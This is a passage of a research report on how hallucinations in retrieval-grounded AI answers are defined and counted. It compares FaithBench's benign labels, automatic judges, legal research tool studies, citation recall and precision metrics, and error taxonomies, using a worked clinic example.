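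People who agree that an answer contains an error may still mark different words. For sentence C ("Patient numbers rose 20%"), one annotator might mark "20%" and another "rose 20%". Belikova and Rykov measured the effect with a dataset that keeps every annotator's marks, scoring each person's marks against the others' as if that person were a detector. When the rule required identical boundaries, the average score was 0.288 if the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.071 if it was all the text that any of them had marked. When the rule accepted any mark inside the reference, switching from the first reference to the second raised the average score from 0.410 to 0.750.

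### "Benign" hallucinations in FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave disputed cases their own labels. They collected summaries of 66 short passages by ten models, choosing passages for which automatic detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect text with one of three labels:

- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that is not benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is "neither supported by the passage, nor inferrable from it, nor factual".
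- Benign: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it.
- Questionable: text that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

A summary with no marked text counts as consistent.

These definitions are hard to apply to B. A reader can infer B from the source, so it cannot be an extrinsic hallucination. But logical reasoning supports it, so it could be a benign hallucination, which the definition describes as "clearly a hallucination". B would then count as harmless because it can be inferred, but still as unfaithful.

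The definitions fit together better if benign hallucinations are only those that need something from outside the passage. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as information that is absent from the article but supported by world knowledge. On this reading, B is consistent. Since the original definition permits both readings, two careful annotators could label B differently.

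The labels also mix faithfulness with factuality. Sentence F ("The rise followed an advertising campaign") would be extrinsic if there had been no campaign, but could be benign if there had been one and the annotator knew about it, even though the clinic's report is the same in both cases.

Bao and colleagues published each model's hallucination rate under three counting rules. The numbers in brackets are ranks, with 1 for the lowest rate.

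| Model | Unwanted only (%) | Plus questionable (%) | Plus benign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34 (1) | 52.46 (1) | 65.57 (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.26 (2) | 54.10 (2) | 62.30 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.54 (3) | 55.74 (3) | 67.21 (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18 (4) | 62.30 (5) | 83.61 (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.46 (5) | 59.02 (4) | 65.57 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.10 (6) | 70.49 (6) | 80.33 (6) |
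| Phi-3 mini | 63.93 (7) | 73.77 (7) | 78.69 (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.85 (8) | 78.69 (9) | 85.25 (9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.49 (9) | 75.41 (8) | 83.61 (7) |
| Command R | 73.77 (10) | 83.61 (10) | 93.44 (10) |

The average hallucination rate rises from 56% under the narrowest rule to 77% under the widest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls furthest, from fourth place to seventh, because benign additions were the worst fault in 21.31% of its summaries. Under the widest rule it ties with Qwen2.5 7B, which produced unwanted hallucinations far more often. Readers who wanted background information would probably have preferred Claude's summaries, but those who needed a strict record of the passage might not have.

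The rates are given to two decimal places but are less exact than that. They match counts out of 61 summaries per model, so one summary changes a rate by 1.6 percentage points. Phi-3 mini ranks two places above Claude under the widest rule because of three summaries. The passages were also unusually difficult, so all the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary documents.

Annotators agreed less when grey-area summaries were included. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries alone. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category. These figures were measured after a round of discussion. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

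### From labels to leaderboards

Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench to build FaithJudge, an automatic judge. For each summary it assesses, the judge is given examples of other models' summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels. In the main test, they left out the benign and questionable summaries. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, which is the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on consistent summaries. Without the examples, it reached at most 68.8%.

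The judge's accuracy was lower, at 77.6%, on the summaries Tamber and colleagues used for their leaderboard, where they included the grey cases and counted them as hallucinated. The judge was especially inconsistent on benign summaries, accepting 50 of 84 and rejecting 34. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a separate label, the judge applied it to only 10 of the 84, and they went back to two labels. A model that often adds welcome background information would therefore lose points for it only some of the time.

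The leaderboard has 511 test items, most of them from RAGTruth. Because the judge learns from RAGTruth's labelled answers, it probably also applies the rule about blank fields to answers from new models. An answer that fails to do the task also counts as hallucinated, even if it contains no false or unsupported claim.

The choice of judge can affect the measured rate as much as the labelling rule does. Tamber and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and examples and had them judge the same 511 answers by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged hallucinations in 29 answers, o3-mini itself in 64 and Llama 4 Maverick in 94, so the measured rate ranged from 5.7% to 18.4%.

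Vectara, the company behind FaithBench and FaithJudge, also runs an older leaderboard, which had ranked more than 130 models by 2025. It uses a small trained detector called HHEM instead of a prompted judge. HHEM was trained partly on RAGTruth's training data, so the decisions of RAGTruth's annotators may affect the scores of models built after the data was labelled.

### Instructions for automatic checkers

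Instructions for checkers differ mainly in how they treat information that the source implies but does not state. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same "according to" test as Rashkin and colleagues, and B would pass it.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) gives models not specially trained for the task a stricter instruction, under which an answer fails if it "provides new information beyond the content provided" in the source. Taken literally, this could exclude B, because 25% does not appear in the clinic's report. But the same prompt passes an answer if the source supports all the information in it, and the two patient counts do support 25%. The prompt does not specify whether the result of a calculation is new information, so the checker has to decide.

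The FACTS Grounding prompt, which requires "straightforward, indisputable evidence", falls between these. B would probably pass, since a single division is hard to dispute, but H might fail because the night ward could have reopened.

A checker's training labels can also conflict with its instructions. Yamada and Arase trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B using the prompt from RAGTruth, which exempts information inferred from the source. But the training labels came from annotators whose rules counted inferred details as hallucinations. If the prompt and the label disagree about an example, training pushes the model towards the label.

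Doubtful labels also limit how well benchmarks can compare checkers. Si and colleagues tested their checker on cleaned versions of two benchmarks because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled. Their checker scored 86.4 on average and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1. That 0.3-point gap is much smaller than the share of doubtful examples in the original benchmarks.

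### Correct inferences that checkers reject

A direct test of this problem would give checkers correct derived claims and count how many they rejected. Chegini and colleagues' results come close because they cover datasets that require different amounts of reasoning. Their checker, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to detect hallucinations, reasoned in writing before each verdict.

| Dataset | Subject | Faithful answers wrongly flagged (%) | Hallucinated answers caught (%) |
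|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | COVID-19 | 4.2 | 95.6 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 11.6 | 85.0 |
| RAGTruth | Mixed tasks | 12.2 | 75.6 |
| HaluEval | General knowledge | 15.0 | 83.4 |
| FinanceBench | Company finances | 36.2 | 76.0 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic from a text | 45.0 | 76.4 |

The checker wrongly flagged faithful answers most often on DROP and FinanceBench, where a correct answer often has to be calculated. This fits the finding by Havaldar and colleagues that several checkers recognised only about half of implied claims. But the checker also missed about a quarter of the hallucinated answers in these two datasets, so its errors may come from difficulty with numbers rather than from treating inferred claims as unsupported. The results do not separate calculated answers from copied ones, and current judges are much stronger than this 8B model from 2024.

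Making the checker more cautious did not solve the problem. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of faithful answers, it still caught 57.4% of hallucinations in CovidQA but only 3.0% in DROP. Written reasoning made some mistakes harder to filter out. In tests where an untrained Llama model wrongly rejected faithful answers, the probability it gave to "hallucinated" rose steadily as it reasoned, so it ended up giving the wrong verdict a high probability.

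Such errors would greatly affect a leaderboard that fails an answer for a single unsupported claim. Suppose a model makes no mistakes and includes one calculated figure in every answer. If a judge wrongly rejected those figures as often as this checker rejected faithful answers in DROP, and accepted everything else, the model's measured hallucination rate would be 45%.

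## Citation and style failures in an error taxonomy

Most of the labelling rules compared so far concern a claim's content. An answer can also have citation or style errors, and evaluators disagree about whether these are hallucinations. In the clinic example, sentences A and G both state that the clinic saw 1,550 patients in 2025, which matches its annual report. A has no citation, and G cites a document that does not contain the figure.

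### Five failures and what they assert

In each row of this table, an answer gives the correct patient count but has a different fault.

| Failure | Example | What it falsely asserts |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Sentence A | Nothing |
| A citation that does not support the claim | Sentence G, if it cites a staff handbook with no patient figures | That the handbook supports the figure |
| A citation to a document that does not exist | The answer cites a "2025 Patient Census" that nobody published | That the census exists and supports the figure |
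| A real citation with wrong details | The answer cites the annual report but gives the wrong publication date | The date |
| A formatting or wording fault | "It seen 1550 patients in 2025" | Usually nothing |

The false assertions in the middle three rows are about documents, not the clinic. Each of these answers is reliable enough for someone who only needs the patient count, but not for someone who has to check or quote it.

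A citation with wrong details can be hard to distinguish from a citation to a non-existent document. For example, a reference may have the right title but the wrong authors, year and page numbers. A practical test is whether a reader could still identify one real document from it. Broken links need separate treatment because the page may have existed when the model cited it.

Some apparent formatting faults change a claim's meaning. For example, some models in Zhang and colleagues' tests wrote "$150" instead of "$150 million". An evaluator should label such a case by its meaning.

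### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) treat missing and wrong citations differently in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and to GPT-4 without retrieval. Legal experts first judged by hand whether each answer was correct, meaning true and relevant, and then checked the citations in the correct answers.

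The study illustrates its labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
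| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

The second and third answers make the same true claim about the law, but Magesh and colleagues count only the third as a hallucination. The second is uncited, and they say an uncited answer "does not actually make any false assertions". They call it incomplete because it lacks the supporting authorities a lawyer needs.

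The study's standard for the answer itself is factuality, not faithfulness. An answer counts as "grounded" only if the documents it cites are the law that governs the question. If a tool retrieves a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction and reports it accurately, the answer is faithful to the retrieved text but misgrounded. An evaluator who measured faithfulness instead could still apply the rule about missing citations.

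The published results for the three legal tools were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The figure dates from March to May 2024. A later article, LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

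The "incomplete" column combines refusals with correct but uncited answers. Counting the uncited answers as hallucinations would therefore raise the hallucination rate from 17% to at most 35% for Lexis+ AI and from about 17% to at most 79% for Ask Practical Law AI. The increase for Ask Practical Law AI would probably be much smaller, because it searches only articles by in-house lawyers and often lacks the documents to answer. Still, two tools with nearly the same hallucination rate could have very different rates under another citation rule.

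The grading instructions in the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) require a citation for every legal proposition that matters to the question, so one missing citation makes the whole answer ungrounded. A single citation can cover two propositions if the document supports both. For example, *Obergefell* can support a sentence about interracial marriage as well as one about same-sex marriage, because the ruling discusses the earlier case on interracial marriage. If one proposition has no citation and another has a wrong one, the answer gets the more serious label, misgrounded.

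The graders were stricter about ten questions that asked for a case citation in the Bluebook format, the standard style in US law. They marked an answer incorrect, and therefore a hallucination, if the year was off by one or if it left out a court that the format required. Counting the missing court as a hallucination doesn't quite fit the study's reasoning, since leaving it out asserts nothing false. The strictness is easier to defend for these questions because the citation was the whole answer.

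To check that the labels were usable, a fourth annotator relabelled 48 answers using only the written instructions. The new labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

### Why a real link is not enough

LexisNexis advertised Lexis+ AI as providing "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues found that this could be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whether or not the case supported the answer.

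When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real 2010 case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool attributed a paragraph to a real bankruptcy rule that does not contain it. A reader can identify the document in both cases, so these are unsupported citations rather than citations to non-existent documents.

The study suggests that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can often expose an invented case by searching for it, but must read and understand the ruling to catch a misused one. Westlaw's tool sometimes described a court as holding the opposite of what it held. Invented cases have still done damage, and at least one New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

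Missing citations can also conceal false claims. Magesh and colleagues report in their preprint that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool wrote the text first, added citations afterwards, and suppressed any case Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, the missing citation was a warning sign, and the reader had no easy way to find the case and see the flag. The claims in these examples were false, so the graders could mark them incorrect without treating the missing citations as hallucinations.

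### Citation recall and citation precision

Rashkin and colleagues' attribution standard is stricter about missing citations because it requires the system to supply the relevant passages, as well as requiring the claim to pass the "according to" test. Sentence B ("Patient numbers rose 25%") passes the test, but it would fail the standard if a search assistant found the clinic's report among many pages and did not cite it. If the user had supplied the report as the only document, the source would already be identified, so B would arguably meet the standard without a citation.

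Failing this standard does not make a claim false or unfaithful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use the "according to" test to measure citations directly, with two scores:

Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need verification

Citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit, both citations count toward T_ps.

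Suppose that an assistant gives this answer about the clinic:

| Statement | Citation | Does the citation fully support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic saw 1,550 patients in 2025. | Annual report | Yes |
| Patient numbers rose 25%. | None | No citation |
| The night ward closed in March 2025. | Annual report | Yes |
| The clinic saw 1,240 patients in 2024. | Staff handbook | No |

The annual report supports all four statements, so the answer is completely faithful to it. However, citations support only two of the four statements, and only two of the three citations are sound:

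Citation recall = 2/4 = 50%

Citation precision = 2/3 = 67%

Citing the annual report for the percentage would raise both scores to 75%. Deleting the staff handbook citation instead would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. The uncited percentage therefore lowers only recall. The wrong citation lowers precision, and recall also falls because the fourth statement has no correct citation.

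The formula for precision can be unfair to calculated claims. Suppose the two patient counts came from separate annual reports, and the assistant cited both after "Patient numbers rose 25%". Together the reports support the claim, so the sentence gets full credit for recall. But neither report alone supports any part of a 25% rise, so a literal-minded annotator could mark both citations as giving no support, and the sentence's precision would be zero. An evaluator could avoid this by also accepting citations that supply a necessary input to a calculation.

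Liu, Zhang and Liang require a citation for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt questions to the user and a system's statements about itself, but not calculations. In early 2023 they tested four search assistants, in versions now long out of date, and found average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5%. The recall figure means that nearly half of the sentences lacked full support from their citations, though those sentences were not necessarily false.

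### Uncited claims in current assistants

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that lack a citation from claims that lack support. The study draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and on 1,000 prompts sent to models that the same four companies released between February and May 2026.

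They split web-search answers into individual claims and had a language model look for support for each one, first in the pages cited immediately after the claim, then in the other pages cited in the answer, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. They called a claim ungrounded if none of these pages supported it. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the automated decisions 93% of the time.

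The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also retrieved but did not cite pages that supported 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the system and setting. These claims are faithful to the retrieved material, but a reader who sees only the finished answer cannot tell where they came from. At least 15% to 20% of claims were ungrounded.

Amani and colleagues also had a language model rate the factuality of each group on a scale up to 5. For ChatGPT, the average scores were:

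| Where the support was | Factuality |
|---|---|
| Page cited immediately after the claim | 3.47 |
| Another page cited in the answer | 3.35 |
| Page retrieved but not cited | 3.33 |
| No page found | 2.84 |

Claims supported by an uncited page scored almost as high as claims supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, while claims that no page supported scored much lower. A missing citation was therefore a poor sign of inaccuracy once the evaluator had checked the retrieved pages, which users usually cannot do. The scores come from a small judge model and do not separate derived claims from copied ones. Some derived claims may also have been classed as unsupported because the judge did not recognise the inference.

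Invented links were much rarer than uncited claims. Amani and colleagues classified the cited web addresses as valid, unverifiable, dead or hallucinated, and found that only 1% to 2% were hallucinated. The rate is probably low because the assistants took nearly all their links from search results. It does not measure how often a real page failed to support the claim it was cited for.

References to research papers contain more details that a model can get wrong. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested a research assistant based on Mixtral 8x7B, a much older open model, on scientists' questions about their own papers. The assistant often gave wrong author names, journals or document identifiers for real papers. It also referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and Table 19 of a paper with four tables.

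Ten scientists who had not helped develop the error scheme read the assistant's answers about papers they had written. Only one noticed invented citation details without prompting, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With a checklist of error types, eight did. The sample is small, but it suggests that a taxonomy without a citation category would miss errors that evaluators could find if they looked for them.

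### Where recent taxonomies put these failures

Published taxonomies disagree about which of the five failures are hallucinations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' taxonomy has 20 error patterns in seven categories. They developed it from scientists' comments on 68 answers and revised it after the test with the ten others. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) define 11 types of hallucination and use them to train detectors. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts 16 types of error by the stage of the system that caused them, such as splitting documents into passages or writing the answer.

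The table compares these schemes with the legal study. Where a scheme does not mention a failure directly, the entry is the closest fit.

| Failure | Magesh and colleagues | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | Incomplete | Incomplete | Hallucination if the task required citations | No category |
| Unsupported citation | Hallucination | Incorrect answer or synthesis issue | Hallucination, as a false attribution | No category |
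| Non-existent document | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, as an invented entity | Fabricated content |
| Wrong details | Hallucination, at least in citation questions | Hallucination | Hallucination, as a factual error | No category |
| Formatting or wording | Not labelled | Formatting issue | Hallucination if it breaks the task's requirements | No category |

Xu and colleagues define hallucination most broadly. They include any output that misses a required format, length, subject or tone, or that is repetitive or disjointed. They explain that missing a requirement is a failure to follow instructions, not a contradiction in content. Under this definition, an accurate 120-word summary would be a hallucination if the user had asked for 100 words. An uncited sentence A would presumably be one too if the prompt had asked for citations.

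This affects what their detectors learn. By the paper's approximate figures, about 7,500 of some 61,000 hallucinated training examples, or one in eight, involve the wrong kind of task, an unmet requirement or poor structure. The detectors label the type of fault, so a user could filter these cases out. But Xu and colleagues also train a version that outputs only yes or no, and its users could not tell whether it had flagged an overlong summary or an invented symptom.

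Martin-Boyle and colleagues separate most of these failures, but some of their categories overlap. They split wrong attributions between two categories, depending on whether the assistant mixed up its references or combined papers badly. They also discuss one mistake, the assistant's use of the wrong symbols in an equation, under both incorrect answers and formatting issues. A reader who used the equation would get it wrong, even though the symbols look like a matter of style.

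Their paper also uses the term "precision errors", but in a sense almost opposite to the working definition here, so anyone who uses the term without defining it risks being misunderstood. In the paper, precision errors are incorrect content and "recall errors" are missing content. By that usage, sentence C ("Patient numbers rose 20%") is a precision error and the uncited B is at most a recall error. Under the working definitions, C is a logic error and B is the precision error.

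Leung and colleagues have no category for citations, so a correct but uncited answer contains no error in their scheme. They separate numerical errors from fabricated content, which is useful for classifying calculated figures. In one example, an assistant wrongly added two figures and reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million instead of $30 million. In another, it calculated total liabilities of $85 million from an acquisition, a round of financing and other sums that do not determine the total. The second error is "parametric overreliance", meaning that the model relied on what it had learned in training when it should have said that the documents did not give the answer. Classifying errors by cause helps engineers repair a system, but a reader of the answer usually cannot see the cause.

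### A scheme with separate labels

The following scheme is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it on annotators. It gives each claim four labels:

- **Relation to source:** stated, derived, supported on a named premise, unsupported, or contradicted.
- **Citation:** supporting, missing, unsupporting, non-existent, or wrong in its details.
- **Form:** no fault, or a short description such as "calculation not shown" or "too long".
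- **Severity:** low, medium or high, for a stated use of the answer.

An evaluator first labels the claim by comparing it with all the source material, whether or not the answer cites it. For a search assistant, this includes pages it retrieved but did not cite. The evaluator then checks the citation, so a missing or wrong citation does not change the claim's label.

The next table applies the scheme to the eight clinic sentences, assuming that a manager will use them to plan staffing and that sentences C to F and H have no citation.

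| Sentence | Relation to source | Citation | Form | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It saw 1,550 patients in 2025" | Stated | Missing | No fault | Low |
| B: "Patient numbers rose 25%" | Derived | Missing | Calculation not shown | Low |
| C: "Patient numbers rose 20%" | Contradicted | Missing | Calculation not shown | Medium |
| D: "517 of the 2025 patients were under 18" | Unsupported, because it is too exact | Missing | Calculation not shown | Low |
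| E: "Patient numbers fell in 2025" | Contradicted | Missing | No fault | High |
| F: "The rise followed an advertising campaign" | Unsupported | Missing | No fault | Low |
| G: "It saw 1,550 patients in 2025" | Stated | Unsupporting | No fault | Low |
| H: "It had no night ward at the end of 2025" | Supported if the ward did not reopen | Missing | Premise not stated | Medium |

With these labels, evaluators can calculate different hallucination rates from the same annotations. An evaluator who counts only contradictions would report two hallucinations in eight sentences, or 25%. Adding unsupported claims raises the rate to 50%, and adding G's wrong citation raises it to 63%. If missing citations count too, the rate is 100%. Readers who disagree with the chosen rule can recalculate the rate, but they can't do this for derivable claims using RAGTruth's published counts.

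Four sentences (A, B, D and H) count as precision errors under the working definition, and each relates to the source differently. G fits neither working definition well, because its figure is exact and it has a citation, though the wrong one.

The labels are not fully independent. If C cited the annual report, its citation label would change from "missing" to "unsupporting", because the report contradicts C and so cannot support it. Adding up the faults would then count one mistake twice. To calculate a hallucination rate, an evaluator should count each claim once and report the citation scores separately.

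### Severity and misleading truths

Reiter raises two problems for any scheme of this kind. The first is severity. In his example, a consultation summary wrongly reports vomiting. The error has the same relation to the source whether the summary says the patient or the patient's wife vomited, and only the severity label separates the two cases.

Severity also depends on what the reader will do with the answer. F matters little for staffing, but it could mislead a manager deciding whether to pay for another advertising campaign. The missing citation in A is a small inconvenience in a chat, but a lawyer may be unable to use a legal claim without a citation. Fields already use different scales. Reiter cites a tourism study that grades errors by low, medium or high business impact, and a translation evaluation method that uses "major", "minor" and "neutral".

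Some evidence suggests that annotators can judge importance separately from truth. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, labelled 1,913 claims from Japanese chatbot answers for factuality and, separately, for importance to the question. When a user asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it normally costs money is a main claim, and a claim about hospital fees is supplementary. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all the labels agreed on factuality for 94% of them and on importance for 96%.

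Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models that Niwa and colleagues tested checked these less accurately than supplementary claims. A single average would hide this weakness. But a claim's importance to the question doesn't determine how severe an error in it would be. A wrong drug dose in a side remark would be supplementary in their scheme and could still be the most dangerous error in the answer.

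Reiter's second problem is that a true statement can mislead. A basketball report states that Marc Gasol scored 18 points to lead the Grizzlies, and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. An annotator who labels only the literal statement would mark its relation to the source as "stated" and record no error. Reiter argues that a statement should count as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if it is literally true.

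The scheme can handle this if annotators record a strongly implied claim as a separate claim. The score of 15 points would then be supported, and the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies would be contradicted. Similarly, G's patient count is true, but its citation implies that the cited document gives the figure. A and B do not mislead the reader in this way, because leaving out a reference does not normally imply anything false about a document.

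Annotators sometimes disagree about what a sentence implies. Reiter mentions a report that a basketball team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some readers considered this a hallucination and others did not, because they disagreed about how many players the word covers. Recording the implied claim separately at least lets an evaluator exclude it from the count without changing the literal claim's label.

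## The case for and against calling an uncited derivable claim a hallucination

An evaluator who labels content and citation separately can record sentence B ("Patient numbers rose 25%") as derived from the clinic's report and uncited, without deciding whether it is a hallucination. But anyone who publishes a single hallucination rate has to decide whether to count B. There are arguments for and against counting it, and a third position is that it depends on the task.

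### The argument against the label

The case for leaving B out has three premises:

1. A hallucination is content that the source does not support.
2. A source supports what a reader can infer from it, as well as what it states.
3. A missing citation changes the presentation of a claim, not its content.

If all three are true, a correct derivable claim is not a hallucination, with or without a citation.

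Premise 1 matches most definitions used for grounded generation, but there are exceptions. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts an unhedged statement as a hallucination if it is false, makes no sense or is "unverified in the judgment of a human expert". An expert can verify B in seconds with the clinic's report, but not from the answer alone, and without a citation may not know which document to look for. If the definition assumes an expert who sees only the answer, the missing citation would make B a hallucination, and adding "probably" would stop it from being one. This is odd, because the report leaves no doubt about the 25%.

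B is also not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' narrower test, which counts only false claims as hallucinations. In discussing software agents, they distinguish hallucinations from failures to follow instructions, where the model has the facts right but ignores the goal. If a user asks for a citation after every sentence and the model omits the one after B, the omission fits better as a failure to follow instructions.

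Premise 2 depends on how much inference an evaluator allows. It covers B easily, but it covers sentence H ("It had no night ward at the end of 2025") only if we assume the ward did not reopen. The argument therefore cannot justify uncited inferences as a group, and an evaluator has to check that each one follows.

Accepting premise 2 also affects premise 3. Van Deemter argues that an evaluator should interpret sentences in context, including their implications and metaphors. For example, a weather report that predicts "wall-to-wall sunshine" is not a hallucination just because the weather data don't mention walls. But an evaluator who accepts what a source implies should also consider what an answer implies, and a missing citation can imply something.

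Premise 3 is correct if taken literally. B makes the same claim about the clinic with or without a link, and the Stanford study of legal research tools does not class uncited answers as hallucinations for this reason. But if B is one of four sentences and the other three cite the annual report, a reader may assume that the report states the 25% too.

This resembles what van Deemter, following work by Sakama and colleagues, calls a half-truth. In their example, a man boasts of his permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt. Van Deemter expresses the idea in a logic of beliefs, which in simplified form is:

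C(p) ∧ ¬C(r) ∧ B(p → r), where p is true and r is false

The speaker communicates p but not r, and the hearer believes that r follows from p. In the clinic example, p is the 25% rise and r is "the report states the 25% figure".

A missing citation can also suggest the opposite. If an assistant normally cites everything it takes from a document, a reader may conclude that B has no basis in the report because it has no citation. Van Deemter describes a similar inference, in which listeners conclude that no hurricane is coming because a weather forecast does not mention one. Both conclusions about B are wrong, since the report does not state the percentage but does support it.

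Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. A missing citation does not change the claim about the clinic, but it can also imply a claim about the document. The argument still shows that B is not a hallucination, but it does not show that the whole answer has no misleading implications. For B, the harm is small because a reader who looks for 25% in the report will find the two counts used to calculate it.

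### The argument for strict labelling

The case for including B starts from what users need:

1. Some systems promise users that they can trace every claim to a source.
2. A reader cannot trace an inference that the answer does not show.
3. Models often infer wrongly or rely on outdated knowledge.
4. Evaluators should therefore flag uncited inferences as hallucinations.

Yu and colleagues give a good example of the first premise, in which a customer asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The details differ between plans and change over time, so the answer should come from the company's current documents rather than the model's memory. They restrict the evidence to the retrieved documents so that anyone can verify a claim by inspecting them, which they call "a prerequisite for auditable deployment". This requirement makes sense for customer service, but developers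 of other systems don't promise that every claim can be verified this way.

Their own checking program shows that the second premise is too strong. The free-trial claim rests on three separate sentences. The program first compares the claim with overlapping pairs of sentences and finds too little evidence in any pair. It then processes the whole policy and identifies the three supporting sentences. A checker can therefore trace a claim that no sentence states if it looks beyond individual passages.

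A calculated figure is harder to trace, because the reader needs the operation as well as the inputs. B is easy to trace because the report contains only two annual totals. If it had ten, a reader who saw only "up 25%" would have 45 pairs of years to try. The second premise is therefore nearly true of long calculations and large tables. But in B's case, adding "(310 / 1,240)" to the answer would solve the problem.

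Niu and colleagues give the third premise as their reason for labelling even possibly true additions as hallucinations. But their examples are facts a model adds from outside the source, such as the name of a local officer. If the model uses the two counts in the report, outdated knowledge cannot make B wrong. A calculation error could, but the result would contradict the source, as sentence C ("Patient numbers rose 20%") does, and an evaluator would already count it as an error. The third premise therefore gives readers a reason to check B but does not identify anything wrong with it.

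### Primer's "soft fail"

A more difficult example comes from Primer, which sells AI tools to defence and intelligence agencies, among others, and so has a commercial interest in strict checking. Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) describes its system for finding and correcting errors in answers based on retrieved documents.

In the example, a user asks whether UK special forces are operating in Ukraine. One source reports that, according to leaked US documents, the UK had sent up to 50 special forces personnel. The other reports a claim by the FSB, Russia's security service, that it stopped British special forces from helping Ukrainian troops land on a sandbar in the Black Sea. The FSB says it captured a senior Ukrainian officer and offers his details as proof of "the SBS's direct involvement".

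Primer distinguishes two kinds of error:

- A hard fail changes what the answer claims. In the example, the answer reverses the roles and has Ukrainian special forces assisting a British operation.
- A soft fail adds an inference that the source does not spell out. Here, the answer has British special forces assisting "the SBS, Ukraine's special forces".

According to Primer, the model "correctly infers" what SBS means, but the system flags the sentence because the source does not explain the abbreviation.

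The inference is wrong. The SBS is the Special Boat Service, a British naval special forces unit, which also fits the source's subject of alleged British involvement, so the soft fail puts a British unit on the Ukrainian side. In a footnote to the post, Primer says it deliberately inserted a factual inconsistency and invites readers to find it, but doesn't identify it. The SBS sentence may be that planted error or an unintentional mistake.

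Either way, the example is a better argument for strict checking than Primer's own explanation. Many readers would not know the abbreviation and would accept the sentence, but a flag would prompt them to look it up. Primer also warns that jargon in military documents and biomedical reports can confuse human experts as well as models.

However, the example does not support treating B the same way. The SBS sentence depends on a false outside premise about what an abbreviation means, whereas B depends only on arithmetic with two figures from the report. A rule that flags both may be useful when nobody has checked either, but a check shows that only the SBS sentence is wrong.

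### Whether a flag should say "hallucination"

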